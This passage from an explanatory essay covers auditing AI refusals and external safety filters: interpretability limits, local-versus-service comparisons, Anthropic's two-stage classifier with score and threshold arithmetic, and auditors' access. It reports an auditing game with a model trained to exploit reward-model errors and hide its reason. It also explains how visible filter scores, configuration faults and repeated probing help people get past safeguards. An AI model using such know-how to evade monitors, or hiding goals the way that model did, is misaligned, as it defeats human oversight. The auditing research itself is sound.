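Feature names can also mislead people reading the graph. Researchers usually name a feature after looking at the text that activates it most. In Anthropic's example, the available text made one feature look specific to making bombs, but further tests showed that a username containing "bombayrocks" activated it more strongly than "How to make a bomb" did.

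Interventions can rule out many wrong explanations, but more than one explanation may remain. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this on networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, a function of two inputs that returns 1 if exactly one of them is 1. A program can compute XOR in several ways, such as checking for "A or B, but not both" or for "A without B, or B without A".

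The researchers looked for explanations in two ways. First they searched for *circuits*, parts of the network that compute XOR on their own. They found many error-free circuits, and for a single circuit they found several consistent accounts of what its neurons compute. Then they started with a possible algorithm and looked for neurons that behave like its intermediate steps, even when the researchers changed those neurons' activations. Two different algorithms passed this test perfectly, each in more than one place in the network.

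Different programs can give the same outputs, as the observationally equivalent filters do, and full access to the network apparently does not always show which program it is running. The evidence for this comes from tiny networks doing simple tasks. Nobody can check every candidate explanation in a large language model, so it is unclear how many would account for a refusal equally well.

Méloux and colleagues discuss whether researchers need a unique explanation. One option is to accept any explanation that predicts the network's behaviour and allows people to control it. That is probably enough for an operator who wants to know how often a model will refuse harmless sports questions. It is less satisfactory for a developer who plans to retrain the model, because two explanations that agree on every test so far may imply different results from retraining.

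### A local copy of the model behind a service

Internal evidence can help identify an external filter when a service runs an open model. Suppose a company offers a chatbot based on an open version of Llama. A tester asks it, "How do I best choke an opponent in Judo?" five times and gets the same refusal each time. The tester then runs the published weights locally and asks the same question 50 times. The local copy answers every time, and its refusal score is low before it writes the first word.

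The local copy's true refusal rate is probably below 6%, by the rule of three. If the service ran the same model in the same way with no filter, the chance of five refusals in a row would be less than one in a million. The refusals must therefore have another source, and a filter is an obvious candidate.

This inference depends on several assumptions:

- The weights are the same. Services often store weights with fewer digits to save memory, which can change refusals. Rager and colleagues tested an open model that Perplexity AI had retrained to remove political censorship. The normal version answered sensitive questions about China, but a compressed copy refused some of them.
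- The model reads the same text. The service may add instructions, earlier conversation or search results. Even the formatting around a request matters. With incomplete formatting, Llama 3's refusal rate for one set of harmful requests fell from 96% to 58.9% in a test by Zhao and colleagues.
- The sampling is the same, and there are enough local runs. Sampling settings control how randomly a model picks each word. If a model refuses a question 10% of the time, five local runs will produce five answers 59% of the time, but 50 runs will produce 50 answers only about 0.5% of the time.
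- The service sent the question to this model. It may have used a fallback or a newer version under the same name.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much the conclusion depends on the numbers chosen. Before the test, the tester assigns a probability of 0.5 to a filter, 0.3 to the unchanged published model and 0.2 to a model whose weights or instructions the company has changed. A filter and a changed model would each have a 50% chance of producing the five refusals, while the unchanged model would have almost no chance.

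| Explanation | Probability before | Chance of five refusals | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| External filter | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| Published model, unchanged | 0.3 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |
| Changed weights or instructions | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.29 |

The local test has ruled out the unchanged model. But a filter is still 2.5 times as likely as a changed model, because the refusals were equally likely under both explanations. More local runs with the same settings would not change this ratio.

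The tester can check the remaining alternative, a changed model, by varying the local set-up. This could mean adding several plausible instructions, such as "Discuss only our products", and trying compressed copies of the weights. If the local copy still answers under all of these, a changed model is less likely. If it starts refusing under an ordinary instruction, the case for a filter is weaker.

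Activations can add to the evidence from the 50 answers by showing how close the model came to refusing. Zhao and colleagues found that Llama 2's activations had an average cosine similarity to the refusal direction of 0.57 for requests the model refused and −0.14 for those it answered. If the judo question scored −0.2, a slight change in the weights or formatting would be unlikely to cause a refusal, but at 0.4 it might. The tester should measure similarity to several refusal directions, since different kinds of refusal don't share exactly the same one.

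The comparison between the local copy and the service has four possible results:

| Local copy | Service | What could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | Answers | No filter, a filter that didn't block, or another model that answered |
| Answers | Refuses | A filter, or changed weights, instructions or settings |
| Refuses | Refuses | A trained refusal, or an input filter that acted first |
| Refuses | Answers | Changed weights, instructions or settings, or another model that answered |

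In the third result, high scores for harm and refusal in the local copy show that the model would have refused the question, but not that it did. An input filter could have blocked the question before it reached the service's model, in which case that model computed no activations for the request.

Even the second result shows little about a filter beyond its existence and one thing it blocks. The local copy's activations would be the same regardless of the type of filter the service used, the text the filter checked, or its threshold.

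### Do auditors with more access find more?

The experiments so far test particular tools. Another kind of study compares what auditors find when they have different levels of access to the same model.

In March 2025, Anthropic reported on a blind auditing game in which four teams had to find the hidden objective of a model its researchers had trained. The model exploited errors in *reward models*, which score a language model's answers during training. It did things it had learned that reward models score highly, even when users wouldn't want them, and concealed its reason.

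The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data all discovered the objective, using several methods, including sparse autoencoders and searches of the training data. The fourth team, which could only query the model through an API, did not discover it.

This result favours greater access, but one team with limited access is a very small sample. If access made no difference and exactly one of the four teams failed, there would be a 1 in 4 chance that it was the team with limited access. The game also can't show which part of the access mattered, because the other three teams had both the weights and the training data. A team could have found the decisive clue by reading documents, without examining any activations.

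In December 2025, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues released an open copy of the model and its datasets for testing auditing methods (*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*). Other researchers could now repeat the game with many teams, giving some only the weights and others only the data, to separate the effects of the two kinds of access.

Tests that use only a model's text, without its activations, can also do well. Rager and colleagues tried to recover the topics that Tulu 3 8B, an open model, had learned to refuse. They could check their results because the developers had published the model's safety training data, which covered 36 topics. Asking the model to list its forbidden topics recovered 28 of them. An automated search that used up to 1,000 prompts recovered 30 according to the paper's category counts, or 31 according to its summary.

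Access to internal records still had an advantage, because reading the published training data would have revealed all 36 topics at once. But a plain question missed only eight of them. Four of these were requests that treat the model as a person, such as a user sharing a dream, and the other four were questions that nobody can answer or that the model isn't equipped to handle. The questions and the search both found all 16 topics in the categories for harmful language, malicious uses, misinformation, privacy, safety and social impact.

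Plain questions worked less well on DeepSeek-R1-70B, where they did not reveal the politically sensitive topics that the automated search found. A model that openly describes its refusals is easier to audit from its outputs than one that has learned to avoid discussing them, and an auditor may not know in advance which kind of model they are testing.

These studies are only a partial guide to auditing filters. The hidden objective and the refused topics came from a model's training, so they affect its weights, and the training data sometimes describes them directly. But an external filter's decisions may have played no part in that training. The tasks also differ, because a team in the auditing game had to identify only one objective, while an auditor of a filter may need to know which requests it blocks, how often it makes mistakes and where its threshold lies.

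An auditor who has all of the answering model's weights but no access to the filter can therefore study the filter only by sending queries, just like the team without access to the weights.

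## The filter's own scores and logs, and who can see them

A provider that runs an external filter can log the filter's decisions directly instead of inferring them from refusals. For each exchange, its software can store the score, the threshold, the time and the filter's version. Outsiders rarely see these records, but Anthropic has described one of its filters in enough detail to show what they would contain.

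### How a two-stage filter reaches a verdict

The filter in *Constitutional Classifiers++* looks for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The version for live use guards Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its first stage is an activation probe that checks every exchange while the model writes. At each token, the probe multiplies the model's activations by weights it learned in training, adds up the results and adds a constant. This sum is the *logit*. It can be any number, and a standard formula converts it into a score between 0 and 1:

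score = 1 / (1 + e^(−logit))

A logit of 0 gives a score of 0.5, and a logit of 2 gives 0.88.

A single odd token can produce a very high logit, so Anthropic's researchers averaged the logits over 16 tokens when they trained their test probes. If 15 tokens have a logit of −2 and one has a logit of 8, the average logit is −1.375, which gives a score of 0.20, while the one token by itself would score above 0.999. In use, the filter keeps a running average instead, which requires storing only one number.

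The probe needs little enough computation to run on everything. For an open model with 27 billion weights, the paper estimates that a probe on all layers needs about 377,000 calculations per token. A small separate model would need about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

If the probe's score exceeds a threshold, the service sends the exchange to an external classifier, a version of Claude Haiku 4.5 that Anthropic trained for this purpose. It reads the answer together with the question. The filter then combines the two results:

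final logit = 0.55 × probe logit + 0.45 × classifier logit

The probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes, so combining them works better than using either one alone. The exact weights matter little, since equal weights did almost as well in the tests.

With an escalation rate of about 5.5% and a flag rate of 0.05%, a filter that blocks everything it flags has escalated and cleared about 5.45% of the answers it delivers, or one in 18. Readers can't tell from the answers which ones were escalated. Someone who reads 20 randomly chosen answers has about a 67% chance of reading at least one escalated answer. The chance is presumably higher for a biology student's own questions, because they are closer to what the filter looks for.

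### What the flag rate measures

Anthropic measured these rates in a *shadow deployment*, in which a filter classifies real traffic without affecting what users receive. The test ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. Only the internal records showed what the new filter would have blocked.

The paper compares the filter's flag rate of 0.05% with 0.38% for its predecessor. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, an article for general readers, calls this an 87% drop. But the two figures measure different things. The 0.38%, from Sharma and colleagues, is the increase in refusals that the predecessor caused across 5,000 conversations in Claude's public app, or 19 conversations. The 0.05% is a share of queries, and one conversation can contain many queries.

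The paper also contains a closer comparison, for which Anthropic rebuilt the older design and measured each system's refusals on live traffic:

| System | Computing cost (rebuilt predecessor = 100) | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt predecessor, with separate input and output filters | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade without a probe | 27.8 | 0.036% |
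| Two-stage cascade with a probe | 3.5 | 0.050% |

By this measure, the drop from the predecessor is about 32%, and two intermediate versions refused less than the final one. The probe's clearest benefit here is that it uses little compute, though the paper also reports that the final system was the hardest for testers to defeat.

The article for general readers describes 0.05% as the refusal rate on harmless queries, but the paper defines it as a share of all queries. Suppose one query in 10,000 asked for help with such weapons and the filter caught every one. A fifth of its flags would be correct, and its false-positive rate would be about 0.04%. To find the real proportion of correct flags, someone has to read a sample of the flagged exchanges.

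### A trace, field by field

Suppose the provider behind the bank's chatbot uses a filter of the same design against fraud, and a customer asks how thieves copy bank cards. The trace below and its thresholds are invented because *Constitutional Classifiers++* does not give the live system's thresholds.

| Field | Component 1: probe | Component 2: external classifier | Component 3: final decision |
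|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 7.2 | 3.0 | 4.1 |
| Input read | Activations up to token 180 of the answer | The question and 180 tokens of the answer | The two scores |
| Score | 0.61 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Threshold | 0.40 | None of its own | 0.50 |
| Decision | Escalate | None of its own | Deliver |
| Time since the request | 2.10 seconds | 2.25 seconds | 2.25 seconds |

The final score is 0.55 × 0.61 + 0.45 × 0.30, or about 0.47. This is below the threshold, so the customer gets the answer. If the external classifier had returned 0.37 instead of 0.30, the final score would have been 0.502, and the filter would have blocked the answer.

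This calculation averages the scores, while Anthropic's filter averages the logits. The two methods give the same rounded results in both cases above, but they can lead to opposite decisions. With a probe score of 0.90 and a classifier score of 0.02, averaging the scores gives 0.504, and the answer is blocked. Averaging the logits gives 0.37, and the answer is delivered, because this method gives more weight to very confident scores such as the classifier's 0.02. An investigator therefore needs to know how the filter combines its scores to check a decision.

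The "input read" field matters because the probe scores the answer continuously. The score may differ between token 180 and token 400, so a long answer could produce several escalations. A trace that stored only the last score would omit any higher earlier score.

### What a trace can settle

The example shows that the filter was working, that the probe flagged the exchange as suspicious, and that the second stage cleared it, but the customer can't tell any of this from the paragraph they receive.

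The trace also shows that an increase of 0.07 in the classifier's score would have blocked the exchange. But a final score of 0.47 does not mean that the exchange has a 47% chance of being harmful. Developers often choose a threshold to produce a particular flag rate. In most of their experiments, Anthropic's researchers set the threshold so that the filter flagged 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. The share of ordinary exchanges that score higher than this one is a more useful measure of suspicion, but calculating it requires the scores of many exchanges.

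Comparing traces from before and after an update can show what the update did. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Claude Fable 5 launched with a classifier that sent almost all biology questions to a weaker model. Anthropic then rewrote the classifier's rules, created new training data from them and retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, the new version reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85%.

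Raising the threshold can also reduce fallbacks, but it leaves the scores unchanged. Suppose the old version scored a question about blood test results at 0.80 and one about virus research at 0.60, with a threshold of 0.50. A threshold high enough to release the first question would also release the second. A retrained classifier could score them at 0.20 and 0.70, which would release only the blood test question. Someone with the scores from before and after the update can tell retraining from a new threshold. An outsider would need to have tested both questions before the update, and would still learn only the verdicts.

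Anthropic reports that the retrained classifier still generally reacts to harmful requests and to research with both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic gives no error rates for either version, so the 85% figure does not show how many of the remaining fallbacks are mistakes.

### What a trace leaves open

A score doesn't show what produced it. The 0.30 in the example could reflect the topic, the tone or the level of detail in the answer, and the developer may not know which. Anthropic trained its experimental probe on labels from another classifier, so there was no written rule behind each score for an investigator to look up. Examining the activations would raise the same interpretation problems as it does for trained refusals.

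The log may also be incomplete. *Constitutional Classifiers++* warns that faults in the surrounding software or its settings can make even a perfect classifier ineffective. If a fault lets an exchange bypass the filter, the log may contain no entry for it, and someone who reads only the log would not notice the fault.

An auditor can check a log for missing entries by sending test requests and searching the log for each one. If the auditor sends 300 requests and finds all 300, the share of missing entries is below about 1% at 95% confidence, by the rule of three. This works only if the provider can't recognise the auditor's requests and treat them differently.

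Finally, the version number in a log could be wrong. To check it, the auditor can run that version of the filter on a sample of stored exchanges and compare the new scores with the logged ones. Matching scores would be good evidence that the log came from that version or a very similar one. They would not prove that the live service acted on those scores, so the auditor should also compare the logged decisions with the answers that test accounts received. The cryptographic proofs that Le Merrer and Trédan suggest could one day make this check more reliable.

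### What operators already receive

Businesses that build applications on rented models can see some of the filter's scores and logs, but often not enough to find which delivered answers came closest to being blocked. AWS's example trace contains no score. Microsoft gives these businesses only a coarse grade, and its documentation shows no grade in the response when all the text passes.

An operator who runs an openly available filter can record everything it returns, though filters such as HaloGuard return only a verdict and a category. Stored scores are more useful. Cognetti and Krishnamachari kept Jev's score for every text, so they could calculate the effect of a higher threshold without resending any requests.

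An operator's trace also covers only the filter that produced it. If the bank puts its own filter around a model whose developer runs another, the bank's trace won't cover the developer's filter. An empty reply caused by the developer's filter could then look to the bank like a fault in the model.

### The dispute over auditors' access

Outside auditors usually have less information than operators, and researchers disagree about how much they should get. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue that auditors who can only send queries will miss important problems. For example, they say, such auditors cannot study an input or output filter separately from the rest of the system.

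They distinguish three further kinds of access. *Grey-box* access provides some internal information, which for a filter could mean its scores. *White-box* access covers everything in the system, including the weights. *Outside-the-box* access covers information about the system, such as documentation, code, training data and the developer's own test results.

In the laboratory, Yang and colleagues could test an output filter only by getting the answering model to reproduce their texts. An auditor with access to the filter itself could give it 1,000 prepared answers directly and record each score.

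Casper and colleagues also argue that findings from queries do little to help a developer fix the system. The developer can train it on the examples that failed, but the underlying fault may remain. A developer who knows the auditor's tests could fix only the cases they cover.

Cen and Alur reply that much of this additional information does not determine what a system does. Two models can share training data, a training method or an architecture and still behave differently. A diagram of a filter's components would show that a probe runs before a classifier, but not which questions they block. Queries test the finished product, as a crash test does, and expose less private data.

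The two papers disagree less than this suggests, since Cen and Alur accept that some audits need more than queries, and Casper and colleagues do not want auditors to stop sending them. In practice, they differ over what they would treat as a normal audit. Casper and colleagues have a strong case for filters, because a refusal alone doesn't show which layer needs repair. But an auditor who tested only the filter could also go wrong, because a filter can perform perfectly on prepared texts while the live service fails to send it some of the traffic.

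### What two government institutes received

Casper and colleagues wrote in early 2024 that, as far as the public knew, outside audits of the leading models had relied on queries and limited documentation. By 2025, two government bodies had much more access: UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* and OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI*, both dated 12 September 2025, list what the evaluators received.

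| Kind of access | Anthropic, to both institutes | OpenAI, to UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased safeguards | Early versions of its classifiers | Prototypes |
| Models with fewer safeguards | A range from unprotected to fully protected | Variants without certain guardrails |
| Documents | Architecture, known weaknesses and detailed content rules | Safeguard design and internal rules on biological misuse |
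| Signals from the filters | Classifier scores in real time | The reasoning that its monitoring models write |
| Control over layers | Several configurations to compare | Selected safeguards and account bans switched off |

Switching off one safeguard can identify the source of a refusal even without a record of which safeguard acted. If a service refuses a question with its output filter on and answers the same question with the filter off, the output filter was responsible. If two layers would each refuse the question, the service still refuses when only one is switched off, so testers have to try on/off combinations, and three layers have eight of these.

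The monitors' reasoning gives a reason for a verdict, which the trace otherwise lacks, but Casper and colleagues point out that the justifications language models give for their decisions often do not match how they reached them. The reasoning can still suggest where to look for a weakness. To confirm that a stated reason mattered, a tester would have to change the feature it cites in the exchange and see whether the verdict changes.

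Both companies changed their safeguards as a result. One discovery led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards instead of fixing a single fault. This may have been the move to classifiers that read questions and answers together. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes that move and thanks both institutes for testing, but neither document connects the move to the discovery.

UK AISI began testing OpenAI's safeguards in May 2025 and continued through the release of GPT-5 in August. It sent more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product or how it enforced its rules, and to others by training its classifiers further. The testers also found errors in the product's settings that let harmful content in or out without triggering moderation. OpenAI says these discoveries came from testing the complete product, which supports Cen and Alur's case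 for testing the system as people use it.

These accounts come from the companies, which chose what to publish. UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that both companies provided in-depth access, including tools and safeguard details that are not public. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) confirms the collaboration and refers readers to the companies' posts. Neither statement lists individual findings.

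The accounts also lack a comparison group. OpenAI writes that the access exposed some failures that would have been much harder to find without it. This is plausible, but unlike in the auditing game with a hidden objective, no second team did the same task with only query access. We therefore can't tell how many of the problems an ordinary tester would have found, or whether the scores, the documents or the extra time helped most.

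### Access by agreement and by law

The American and British institutes depend on the companies' consent. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced the first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024. The agreements provided for access to major new models before and after release. CAISI continues the work of the institute that signed them. OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* calls for the federal government to lead testing of the most advanced systems and for a stronger CAISI.

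Article 92 of the EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose AI models and to request access to them through an API or other technical means, including source code. The Commission's enforcement powers over these models began in August 2026. But the article refers to access to the model, and an external filter is separate software, so a provider could dispute whether the article requires it to hand over the filter's scores and logs.

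Other laws limit what auditors can demand. Cen and Alur cite California's privacy law, whose rules on risk assessments do not require a business to reveal trade secrets. They also cite the EU's rule that authorities may use personal data only as far as necessary and proportionate.

In September 2026, Anthropic committed to *embedded evaluators*, outside experts who work within the company, and OpenAI's chief executive pledged to do the same. Anthropic has also announced a partnership on embedded evaluation with the consulting firm Accenture. Evaluators inside a company would be well placed to check whether logs are complete and match the version in use, especially after updates. But the pledge alone does not guarantee them access to filter scores, and their independence will depend on who employs them. Cen and Alur distinguish external auditors, whom the company hires, from third-party auditors,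 such as regulators, whom it does not hire.

### Privacy, trade secrets and evasion

A filter's logs can contain whatever people told the chatbot, including medical notes and business plans. A provider could remove the text and share only the scores, versions and decisions. An auditor could still see which layer acted and how close each case was to the threshold, but not whether the filter had classified the exchange correctly.

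Sampling reduces how much private text anyone has to read. At the rates in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a service with 10 million exchanges a day would escalate about 550,000 of them and flag about 5,000. An auditor who reads about 385 flagged exchanges, chosen at random, can estimate the share of mistaken flags to within 5 percentage points at 95% confidence. Finding the harmful exchanges that the filter missed takes much more reading, because they are rare among the millions it did not flag.

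Casper and colleagues suggest keeping the system on the developer's servers to protect trade secrets. Auditors could write their tests on a mock version, then have the developer run them on the real one. A provider could handle logs similarly by running the auditor's program and returning only totals. But the auditor would have to trust the provider to run the program on the complete log, which is one of the things the audit should check.

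Auditors would avoid this problem by working at the company's offices. Casper and colleagues compare this to nuclear inspections, for which the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 experts who visit sites in person. They also propose confidentiality agreements and conflict-of-interest rules, as in financial auditing. They argue that with such measures, auditors could pose about the same risk of a leak as the developer's own employees.

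The risk that visible scores will help people evade the filter is harder to avoid. Anthropic gave the government testers live scores because these helped them find weaknesses faster, and the scores would help an attacker in the same way. OpenAI reports that toward the end of UK AISI's work, finding a serious weakness took many attempts that OpenAI's moderation system flagged. An ordinary user would probably have been banned for this, but bans were switched off for UK AISI. If attackers could see the scores, they might need fewer attempts and attract less attention.

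This is a good reason to show live scores only to evaluators the provider has vetted, but a much weaker reason to withhold aggregate figures, such as the share of traffic a filter escalates or the share of its flags that are mistaken. Anthropic has published the share of traffic its own filter escalates, which gives an attacker no feedback on any particular request.
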